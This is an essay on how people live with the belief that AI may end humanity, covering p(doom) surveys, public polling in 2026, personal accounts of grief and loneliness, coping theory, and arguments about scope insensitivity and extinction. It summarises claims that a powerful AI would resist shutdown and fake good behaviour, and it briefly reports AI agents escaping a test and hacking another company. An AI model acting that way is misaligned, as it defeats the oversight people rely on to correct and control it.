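# Living with the Belief That AI May End Humanity: Emotional Responses, Coping, and Concern for Loved Ones versus Concern for All

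## The belief and the ideas needed to discuss it

Some people expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to kill everyone, or to leave people alive but permanently without a say in their own future. Either outcome counts as an AI catastrophe. Those who fear it often call it "doom", and they call the probability a person assigns to it that person's p(doom). A person's timelines, meaning how soon he or she expects AI that far exceeds human ability, matter nearly as much in daily life. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% and timelines of five years has a different problem from someone with the same p(doom) and timelines of fifty years, who may well expect to die of something else before then.

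People who believe AI may end humanity still have to go to work, raise children and decide whether to pay into a pension, and many have written about how they manage. Many notice that they judge how bad the loss would be by the billions of deaths and the generations that would never follow, yet grieve for a daughter, a husband or a few friends.

### Why some informed people expect it

The best-known version of the case is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work.) Yudkowsky argues that nothing limits AI to human ability. He points to AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and passed all human knowledge of the game in about a day. A system far more capable than people could overpower them, and almost any goal would give it a reason to stay switched on and gather resources.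 Its goals therefore matter a great deal, but engineers can only instill them through training, not write them in directly. They must train the system while it is too weak to be dangerous, and the good behavior it learns then may not last once it is strong enough to have new options, including faking good behavior. Engineers normally learn from failures, but here the first serious failure would kill the people who could have learned from it. One careful laboratory couldn't solve the problem by waiting, because others would reach the same point within a couple of years. Yudkowsky thinks people would solve it if they had a century and unlimited retries.

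Doubters reject different steps in this argument. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove, and that predictions of doom don't meet this standard. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also trained in microbiology, told the same outlet that building a lethal virus takes the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that one misplaced piece ruins the result. Others think people will fix problems as they appear, as they did with earlier technologies. That view conflicts with Yudkowsky's point about the first serious failure, and much of the dispute depends on whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten people into acting.

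### How far the estimates spread

The largest set of estimates comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which contacted around 20,000 AI researchers and received 2,778 responses. Of these respondents, 1,321 answered the plainest question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their median answer was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave much higher figures.

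Only 15% of those invited took part, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who led the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very capable machines gave the same median of 5%. This is good reason to trust the figure as a measure of what researchers think. It doesn't show that they can accurately forecast an unprecedented event, and Grace herself treats the answers as rough guesses.

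Forecasters asked a more precise question give figures in a similar range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of AI experts to estimate the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median expert said 2% if AI in 2030 is still no more than a capable assistant, and 10% if by then it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. The same experts would presumably give a lower figure for extinction, which is a much harsher outcome. But their question leaves out a future in which people survive but are powerless.

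Higher probability estimates often refer to events less severe than human extinction. The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030, but the study defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

Individual estimates go much further in both directions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who considers it effectively zero. The notes to Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cite Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who has said about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly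 said 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard University gave a median answer between 40% and 60% beforehand. They had chosen to attend, and they were asked about AI development that continues "unimpeded".

Field suspects that part of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity, since many machine learning experts have had little contact with the main arguments about safety. But Grace found that the researchers who had thought least about the matter were no less worried, at the median, than the rest, which doesn't fit the simplest form of that idea. Perhaps familiarity makes people's views more extreme in both directions without changing the median. A worried person who asks a chatbot will get the impression of more agreement than exists. Kauk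 asked 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. He thinks the models mostly repeat what people have published.

### AI in late 2026, and a wider public

AI systems now work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A common measure of their ability is the longest software task a model can complete four times out of five, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. In April 2026 the record was an hour and a half. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that by May 8 a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had reached three hours and six minutes, close to what forecasters had expected for the end of the year. AI has also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

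Timelines vary as widely as p(doom) estimates. Assuming AI will outdo top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert on the same panel expects it to do so by 2050. Yet 22.3% of 103 AI researchers polled in October said that AGI, by a looser definition, already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

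Warnings that AI could end humanity had circulated for years, but the belief reached the general public in the summer and autumn of 2026. This was partly because the warnings became harder to dismiss once they came from staff of the leading AI companies and followed a real loss of control. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a controlled test and hacked into another company, at first without either company's knowledge, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026). In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*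 (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, then told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

Within days, a Politico survey of 2,064 American adults found that 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk of it, as The Blaze reported in *Poll* (2026). At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Some of the change began before September's headlines and differs by political leaning. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (2026) found that between 2023 and 2026,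 worry about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals but stayed at about 45% among conservatives.

A poll answer is weak evidence of belief, though. CBS News found in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that very few Americans wanted to stop AI altogether that same month. This is hard to reconcile with 17% of them believing, in a way that would change how they live, that the end of humanity is nearly certain.

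### The two communities that wrote about it first

Most people who have described living with the belief held it well before 2026, and most belong to one of two overlapping communities. Rationalists gather around the online forum LessWrong, where they discuss how to reason well and where AI risk has been a subject from the start. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with each dollar or hour, usually counting everyone's welfare equally. One might fund malaria nets abroad rather than a museum at home because the nets save lives. The movement has increasingly focused on AI, and critics complain that this draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination, as Scientific American notes in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Members of both communities are used to putting probabilities on their fears and following an argument where it leads. Their essays are therefore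 unusually explicit, and probably a poor guide to how people outside these communities, such as nurses or bus drivers, reacted to the news in September.

Open discussion of the emotional side grew quickly after April 2022, when Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", a deeply pessimistic post, and several laboratories announced impressive new results within the same two weeks. In *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby (2022) advised alarmed readers of LessWrong to form their own view before reacting to anyone else's; to find their own way of living with it, provided that it kept them in touch with reality; to be gentle with themselves, since coming to terms might take months; to do nothing rash; to accept that they might have nothing to contribute yet; and to consult others before taking any irreversible political step. Forming a view was harder than it sounds. One reader replied that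 he had followed the subject for years and still could not tell whether the people predicting his death were right. Another took comfort in knowing that a great many people in history had faced the end of everything they knew. That same month Chris Scammell and a writer called DivineMango collected the advice then appearing, and in April 2023, after a year of large advances in AI, they published an expanded edition. In that edition of *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* ("alignment" is the task of making an AI's goals match what people want), Scammell and DivineMango (2022) maintain that there is no right way to respond emotionally. Their own ideal is a steadiness that would hold even if the chance of success fell to zero.

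### Whose loss, and how much of it

Arguments about how much to care, and for whom, rely on a few terms from economics and moral philosophy. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and aggregate utility is the sum for everyone affected. If a clinic would give 100 people 3 units of well-being each, and a concert hall would give 20 people 10 units each, the clinic has the higher aggregate utility, 300 versus 200, even though each patient gains less than each concertgoer.

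The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one rescue plan is sure to save 8 people, while another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The second plan's expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 lives, which is higher than the first plan's 8, even though the second plan will almost certainly save no one.

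Impartial concern gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever the people are and whenever they live. Partial concern gives extra weight to particular people because of one's relationship with them. For example, a father on a sinking ferry might be able to reach either his daughter or two children he has never met. Impartial concern would favor saving the two children, while partial concern may lead him to save his daughter. Choosing her need not be selfish, since he might drown in the attempt.

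The person-affecting view is instead about who counts at all. On this view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, the view implies that the outcome is no worse, because there is nobody it is worse for. In the case of extinction, it counts the deaths of some eight billion living people but not the absence of their descendants. Someone can hold this view and still be strictly impartial among the living, caring as much about a stranger in Peru as about a brother.

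### Three kinds of coping

Much of the vocabulary psychologists use for what people do under threat goes back to Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman's *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984). In this account, people first judge whether something they care about is at stake, and then what they could do about it. Stress arises when the demands of the situation seem to strain or exceed their resources. Coping is whatever they then do or think to manage those demands, whether or not it works.

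Problem-focused coping means trying to change the threat, as when a programmer retrains to work on AI safety. Emotion-focused coping means managing the feelings it causes, as when the same programmer goes running, talks to a friend or stays off the news for a week. Lazarus and Folkman held that people lean toward problem-focused coping when they think they can change the situation and toward emotion-focused coping when they think they cannot, and that most people do some of both.

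Folkman later studied men who were caring for partners with AIDS, many of whom were dying. The men could not remove the threat and were severely distressed, yet they also reported frequent good moods. They found the caring worthwhile in itself, replaced goals that had become impossible with ones within reach, and noticed small good events. In 1997 she revised the theory to include meaning-focused coping, in which people draw on their values and beliefs to make a situation bearable. She argued that the good feelings this brings help people keep going when the trouble does not end. A mother with a p(doom) of 40% copes in this way if she keeps reading to her son every night because she believes the evening is good whatever comes after it.

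The fit with AI is imperfect. Folkman's caregivers knew the diagnosis, whereas people who fear an AI catastrophe cannot settle even the first judgment, whether the threat is real, and expert estimates range from near zero to 99%. Still, the categories match what people in these communities worked out for themselves. Scammell and DivineMango grouped posts on well-being separately from posts on determination, a division close to that between emotion-focused and problem-focused coping, and writers in both groups also rely on meaning.

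## What people who expect an AI catastrophe report feeling

In most first-hand accounts, the fear comes and goes. One effective altruist, a mother with a young son, wrote about her own and her friends' feelings after someone pointed out how unnatural it was that they hardly ever discussed them. People around her thought everyone might die within a decade or two, yet they talked mostly about probabilities and plans. A friend of hers compares the experience to crossing an extremely high glass bridge. Most of the time he looks ahead and everything seems normal, but sometimes he looks down and the vertigo overwhelms him. He is cheerful by temperament, so he finds this more disorienting and stressful than harrowing. She feels the same vertigo. She ignores the coming changes for long stretches, then becomes aware of them again, and the idea of a century's worth of change in a single year terrifies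 her.

Her other friends react in different ways. One had a couple of months of low mood and depression when AI began to advance faster than expected. Another sometimes cries when he has to think about what the future might look like. A third felt the danger was real only when talking with someone whose family was much like their own. A friend who thinks doom is likely and close steadies herself by deliberately thinking "we will win". Some people joke about it, and others may feel very little, which doesn't surprise the mother because it is hard to have feelings about something nobody has ever experienced.

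### Loneliness, and plans that no longer make sense

She gives several reasons why people keep quiet. They have no custom to follow for how to feel about the end of the world. They are afraid of sounding extreme if they admit to strong feelings and callous if they don't, and opening up to someone who doesn't understand is alienating. She keeps quiet mainly because the thought horrifies her and she doesn't want to upset others. Some of the people she has talked to feel isolated because nobody around them takes the possibility seriously. Others sympathize with both the worried and the unworried but feel they belong to neither group.

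Loneliness is also prominent in the best-known account by a younger writer. Mahajan (2025), then a student, describes his last weeks as a teenager in *turning 20 in the probable pre apocalypse*. Over one semester, Anthropic's model Claude went from being unable to solve his homework to solving it easily. When a chart showed that AI could now complete four-hour tasks, he was both thrilled and appalled, a mixture he calls "hype-dread". He stopped going to lectures because he could no longer justify the time. He thought his own effect on the risk would almost certainly be negligible, but that if he didn't try now he would never have another chance. For many months he would look at a leaf, a building or a light and cry because he didn't want the world to end. By the time he wrote the essay, he still mourned but cried less, and friends told him he looked happier than he had in months. He mostly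 felt lucky to be alive at such a moment.

In a small survey of 36 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or hoped to, 14 said they often or always felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing that career, and another 12 said they sometimes did. They also complained of too few local jobs and too little mentoring, so the belief that AI may kill everyone is only one possible cause of the loneliness.

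The belief also interferes with ordinary planning. A parent told the mother that it used to be clear what each stage of raising a child would look like, but no longer is. A 15-year-old who replied to Mahajan wasn't sure of having a normal time in high school, let alone college, and wondered whether to study for exams that might not matter in five years. Older readers were divided. One, aged 35, was glad to have found some footing before the world became so strange. Another, about the same age, partly agreed but also thought being 20 had simply felt like this. Several remembered growing up in fear of nuclear war.

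Those replies are a useful caution, because a 20-year-old has no earlier adult life for comparison, but older people also report the disorientation. Accounts like these probably also make the average day look worse than it is, since people tend to write when the feeling is strong. Mahajan told one reader that the essay sounded more depressed than he intended, and that he felt fairly happy on most days.

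### Grief for particular people

The mother thinks the worst thing about an AI catastrophe would be that it could destroy or permanently curtail everything of value across the universe for trillions of years. But the thought that her son might not live to grow up hurts her most.

Her reactions to probabilities follow the same pattern. She was very upset when doctors diagnosed a friend's spouse with a condition that had a 1% chance of being fatal. Yet she is not confident that humanity has even a 99% chance of surviving the most powerful AI, so by her own estimate everyone she knows may be in at least as much danger as that patient. Imagining that everyone would die together slightly eases her fear of her husband's death, which has been her greatest fear for most of her adult life, but it gives her no relief when she thinks about her son.

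She does find some comfort, more than she expected, in a friend's remark that, in expectation, AI will lengthen her son's life. People use the same expected-value arithmetic for rescue plans. Suppose he would live to 80 without advanced AI, but with it has a 30% chance of dying at 10 and a 70% chance of living to 200 thanks to new medicine. His expected lifespan with AI is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 200 = 143 years. These numbers are only an illustration, and a parent might well refuse the gamble.

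Other parents also describe feeling differently about the risk to themselves and the risk to their children. A reader in their fifties told Mahajan that they were fatalistic about their own death but heartbroken for their children in middle school. Mahajan, who has no children, wondered whether his youngest cousin would get to finish high school. A father who lectures on global catastrophes thinks about the risk to his two-year-old every day and says it doesn't trouble him much. The boy spent his first days in intensive care, when his odds of survival were worse than the odds his father now gives him of reaching old age.

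The mother mentions people whose feelings don't center on family. Some are terrified of their own death, and others feel angry and betrayed that humanity would put short-term profit before its own survival. She supposes that a few really feel the loss of the distant future. For the parent of a child with cancer, hope that AI will soon produce a cure might outweigh every other feeling.

### When reassurance stops working

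Some people stay calm because they have found reasons to think the danger is far away. In 2026, a member of the rationalist community described losing this reassurance. The writer had been briefly afraid some years earlier, on first encountering the arguments, and had then relied, half-consciously, on reasons why language models would never far surpass human ability. Then, within a few weeks, those reasons stopped convincing what the writer called their "emotional brain". The writer had nightmares, brooded constantly, and feared that the anxiety would get much worse as AI improved.

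In Lazarus and Folkman's terms, the writer had dealt with the stress at the first judgment by deciding that nothing was at stake yet. That works only as long as the evidence allows it, and AI's fast progress in 2026 made it harder for people who had relied on progress being slow.

But the fear doesn't always grow. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" badly shook one person who replied, but about 18 months later humanity's probable end no longer felt raw and had become an ordinary fact about the world. Another, who had broken down sobbing in the shower at the thought that the world was ending, now volunteers to campaign for a pause in AI development. This person still thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon, but now gets anxious about talking to strangers and preparing presentations. People with a similar p(doom) can evidently feel very different things, and the same person's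 feelings can change over time.

### What therapists hear from people who work on AI safety

A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety has described six typical clients, with identifying details changed. Two are troubled mainly by the future. One, an engineer at a company trying to slow aging, believes that AI will either destroy humanity or cure aging and everything else. He has quit his job because it seemed pointless, and he wonders whether to bother flossing. The other is an anxious woman who can't find out whether she has one year left or five. Her own therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious because she feels that even her therapist doesn't understand her.

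The other four have more familiar troubles, though the belief makes them worse. A researcher has built his whole identity around AI safety and has nobody nearby to discuss it with. An undergraduate works on it without rest until he burns out, then becomes depressed because he can't continue. A graduate applies for many jobs in the field, is rejected from all of them, and takes other work to pay his bills. A computer scientist finds the arguments for extinction sound but loses confidence when eminent colleagues dismiss those who believe them. These portraits suggest what to look for, but they don't show how common each pattern is, and people who see a therapist are more likely than others to be struggling.

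Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website ClearerThinking.org, tried to measure how common such difficulties are by surveying people who work on large and neglected global problems. He described his team's results in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on such careers. The survey asked whether the work was psychologically hard, how hard, in what ways, and what had helped. Respondents were mostly between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Rodriguez (2026), who interviewed Greenberg, puts the total at about 80.

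Respondents picked their difficulties from a list, and the median respondent picked six.

| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Difficulties with other people | 28% |
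| Fear of death | 22% |

Fifty-two percent said these difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few appeared to have generalized anxiety disorder or major depression. Greenberg concludes that most find the work hard without becoming clinically ill.

This survey is weak evidence of how believing in an AI catastrophe affects people. It included people who work on animal welfare or on building the effective altruism community, some of whom may not expect a catastrophe. Respondents chose to take part, and people with something to report had more reason to do so. There was no control group, so we can't tell whether these problems are more common than in other demanding jobs. Early-career academics report several of them about as often. Even with a random sample, percentages based on so few answers could be off by about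 9 to 13 points in either direction, so the order of the top five could easily change. The survey may also understate the rate of clinical disorders, because people who became seriously ill may already have left the field.

Respondents most often complained about work and least often about fear of death. One explained that they almost never feel they have done enough for the day, because the need is effectively unlimited. A nurse in an understaffed hospital might say the same. People who believe their work could help prevent extinction have an unusually strong reason to feel this way, but the survey results do not show how much of the feeling comes from that belief and how much from ordinary overwork.

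Therapists who specialize in clients who expect an AI catastrophe told Rodriguez that the distress tends to change over time. Many people feel a high at first, because they have learned something that seems important and little known, and it gives them a purpose and often a community. Rodriguez felt this herself and is a little embarrassed by it. Later, some slip into a constant, low-level state of emergency, checking the news compulsively and feeling that they must not slow down. Later still, some alternate between frantic work and collapse. If the therapists are right, a survey of newcomers would find more excitement and less exhaustion than Greenberg found.

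### The public after September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic helped bring the fear of extinction to the wider public. He was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and specialized in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires its basic knowledge. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In them, he wrote that the two companies were racing toward AI that could improve itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon and replied that Anthropic had no plan yet.

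Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears the same people "express fear privately", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He denied that this was a marketing stunt, though skeptics have long suspected AI companies of advertising the danger to make their products look powerful. His resignation makes that motive less likely in his case. His account is one person's report about colleagues he did not name, but it fits the effective altruist's explanation of why people around her kept quiet.

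The polls that followed show how many people see a danger, but much less about how they feel. In the Politico survey taken within a week of the posts, 37% of Americans thought it almost certain or a significant risk that AI would destroy humanity, and another 26% saw a moderate risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) kept to that wording, but *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described the same respondents as terrified. People can see a moderate risk and still sleep well, as most people who live near a fault line do.

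Other answers in the same poll also suggest something milder than terror. The Blaze reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue unabated. So at least 15% of respondents saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity but did not choose a pause. Some of them may have thought a pause would fail or would let a rival take the lead. In the same week, CBS News found that most Americans think their country must develop AI faster than China does.

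Most Americans told CBS News that they worry about AI acting on its own, but even more worry about people using AI to harm others. Quinnipiac University found the two worries in the same order two weeks later.

Therapists have noticed a change, though their evidence is informal. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes Candice Thompson, who has practiced for more than 17 years and treats mostly high-achieving technology workers in Silicon Valley. She said that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" and that clients outside the industry felt it too. Rachel Wood, a therapist who studies the psychological effects of technology, asked psychologists at a workshop in Oregon whether clients raised existential worries about AI. About half said yes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*. A psychologist with one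 such client out of forty could have said yes, so the share of clients with these worries could be much smaller. The term "existential" is also loose here, since Wood's own clients often grieve over how fast and irreversibly life is changing, and many people wonder what they will still have to offer once AI does their work.

The sociologist Sherry Turkle, quoted in the same report, compares the mood to depression about climate change. People sense that something is deeply wrong but expect that nothing they do will help, and the feeling becomes general and vague. Mahajan similarly felt that his own impact would be effectively zero, but he also felt he had to act at once.

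### Fear of extinction and fear for jobs

Most figures for "AI anxiety" do not measure fear of extinction. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports that one in four Americans is anxious about AI, a finding from Thriveworks, a therapy provider. That group could include people who expect to lose an accounting job or who dislike what chatbots do to schoolwork. The figure came out two weeks after Coxon's posts, and readers could easily mistake it for the share of people afraid that AI will kill them.

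Jobs appear to be the larger worry. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) cites polling by the Pew Research Center. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. Stories about dread of the future often cite the figure for young adults, although the question was about daily life.

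Therapists' accounts of their clients are consistent with this. Early in 2026, before extinction was in the headlines, the New York psychologist Harvey Lieberman said the fear he heard most often was of becoming useless, according to Mediafax's *Munca în era AI*. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) opened with Coxon's warning and included interviews with two therapists, Jenny and Justin Matthews, who both had more clients anxious about AI. Justin Matthews attributed much of this anxiety to uncertainty about the job market. Neither of the two students interviewed mentioned extinction; one worried about how heavily society relies on AI and the other about privacy.

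In some people, though, the fears are hard to separate, and a poll that asked about one would miss the others. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, thought about AI almost constantly for several days after seeing the latest predictions of doom and learning that people were using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. She compared the worry to a thorn in her shoe that keeps pricking her whatever else she is doing.

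The distinction matters because the two fears can call for opposite plans. One person who replied to the rationalist who had nightmares was calm about extinction, reasoning that nothing could be done about it, but anxious about having to prepare for two futures at once. Giving up a white-collar job now to train as a nurse might be wise if AI takes over office work and leaves people alive, but it would be a poor use of time if everyone has only a few years left.

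## The case for concern that follows the numbers

The mother who thinks extinction could destroy trillions of years of value still hurts most for her son. Many effective altruists would disagree if she concluded from this that he is what she really cares about. They think feelings are a poor measure of large losses, so her grief for eight billion strangers is faint because of a limit of her brain, and its faintness is very weak evidence of what the strangers are worth. They cite research on scope insensitivity, the tendency of feelings, and of willingness to pay, to rise little or not at all as the number of victims rises.

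### Feelings that don't grow with the numbers

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the best-known experiment, a survey of 1,205 shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta. Shoppers read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that a new rule could force owners to cover the ponds with wire nets. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to prevent the deaths. The researchers randomly varied only the number of deaths and the percentage of the waterfowl population it represented.

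| Deaths prevented each year | Share of the region's waterfowl, as shoppers read it | Mean offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 |

The mean offer comes to 4 cents per bird for the smallest number and less than a twentieth of a cent for the largest.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. No shopper saw more than one of the numbers, and the percentages made all three losses look small. In a companion survey about oil spills, 34% of the people asked whether they would pay $1,000 a year said yes, but only 3% named a sum that high when they had to think of one themselves. Many of the answers were probably gestures of goodwill rather than prices people had thought through, though a gesture that ignores the number of victims is still insensitive to scope. Exxon also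 paid for the research, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, when it expected the authorities to claim damages based on surveys like these. It stood to gain if the surveys looked unreliable, though one of the researchers later wrote that the company had put no pressure on them.

The psychologist Paul Slovic found something similar with human lives. He calls the fading of feeling as numbers grow "psychic numbing". In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and others, people placed more value on a water program that would save 4,500 refugees when the refugees' camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In 2007 Slovic, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein reported that people gave about twice as much to one named, hungry girl as to a cause described with statistics. A larger replication in 2023 found no such difference, so it is uncertain whether people give more to a single named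 victim.

### Caring as something one does

Nate Soares has turned these findings into advice on how to live. *On ‘On Caring’* calls his essay a moving appeal to do good, though its writer doesn't share many of his intuitions. Soares admits that a star as big as a billion Earths feels no bigger to him than one as big as a million. He thinks his "care-o-meter" was built for about 150 people and goes no higher. But he believes a death is just as tragic when it is far away or unknown to him, so he concludes that the meter is wrong. Not feeling the emotion, he writes, "doesn't mean that you can't do the caring", just as a brave person can do the right thing while afraid.

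He illustrates the method with a student called Daniel, who hears about an oil spill. Daniel imagines one oiled bird at his feet and finds he would gladly give three minutes or $3 to save it. Thousands of birds need washing, so he multiplies and concludes that saving them all is worth months of work or tens of thousands of dollars to him. Then he applies the same reasoning to hunger, disease, war and the future of humanity. By the end he can't justify even the first $3, because the money would do more good elsewhere.

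The multiplication assumes that Daniel's feeling for one bird is accurate and that each further bird matters as much as the first, but it gives no reason to trust his feeling about one bird over his feeling about thousands. In a 2010 LessWrong post called "Shut Up and Divide?", Wei Dai pointed out that someone who feels little about a billion strangers could just as well divide that small feeling by a billion and conclude that one stranger hardly matters. Few people could accept this while looking at a drowning child, and the child's life surely doesn't matter less because other children are drowning too. That seems to me a good answer for human lives, but it only shows that strangers should count equally with one another, which a mother can accept while still giving her own son extra weight.

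Some readers had more practical worries. One warned against any essay that tells people to stop trusting part of themselves, since ordinary feelings help friends notice when someone is getting carried away. Another thought that cold calculation can lead to very bad decisions if the person doing it misunderstands the world. Experts disagree so widely about AI that any p(doom) used in such a calculation may be badly wrong.

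### The last one percent

The most influential argument about the size of the loss comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger because, as the British Psychological Society explains, even a few survivors could carry on civilization for millions of years.

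Of the roughly eight billion people alive today, the first step kills 7.92 billion and the last step kills the remaining 80 million. If only the living count, the first step is 99 times as bad. But *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that humanity could have 10^16 future lives, more than a million times the number of people now alive. If those lives count, the 80 million deaths are a tiny part of what the last step destroys.

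Someone who holds the person-affecting view will not count them. The argument also depends on the future being long and good, which is a problem for people with a high p(doom). Suppose the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, forever. The expected number of further centuries would be 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …, which adds up to 4. With a risk of 1% per century, it would be 99. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued along these lines that pessimism about the risks reduces the value of preventing any one of them. People who fear AI can answer that the danger is temporary, because the risk may be far lower if humanity learns to build very capable AI safely.

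According to Practical Ethics' *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), philosophers had often cited Parfit's guess about public opinion, but nobody had tested it. Schubert and colleagues tested it on 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They changed "peace" to "no catastrophe" and 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Respondents ranked the three outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which step was bigger. Some groups answered an altered version of the question. The table gives the share who agreed with Parfit that the last step was bigger.

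| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

So Parfit guessed right about the public, even though the new wording favored his own view. With 80% dead instead of 99%, the first step kills only four times as many people as the last, rather than 99 times as many.

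Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate deaths, which they feel strongly about, and neglect the long-term consequences. Results from the zebra version support this, as do those from the sterilization version in Britain, though in the United States the sterilization version produced a difference too small to rule out chance. Respondents who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit. But at least half of those who had just read a reminder about the future still disagreed with him, so neglect of the future can't be the whole explanation. Some of them may hold the person-affecting view. Some respondents may also have guessed from the reminder which answer the researchers wanted, in which case even fewer were really persuaded.

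People who had made reducing the risk of extinction their most important cause answered very differently, with 24 of 28 choosing the last step without any prompt. The researchers found these participants through an effective altruism newsletter and related online groups, where Parfit's argument is familiar, so the participants may have learned the view there.

Later research suggests that teaching people the arithmetic has little effect. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans and Chinese between 2022 and 2024. They asked how much priority reducing the risk of extinction should get, though they did not repeat Parfit's comparison. In one American sample, 63% agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on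 average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5% but thought it would have to be 30% to deserve first place.

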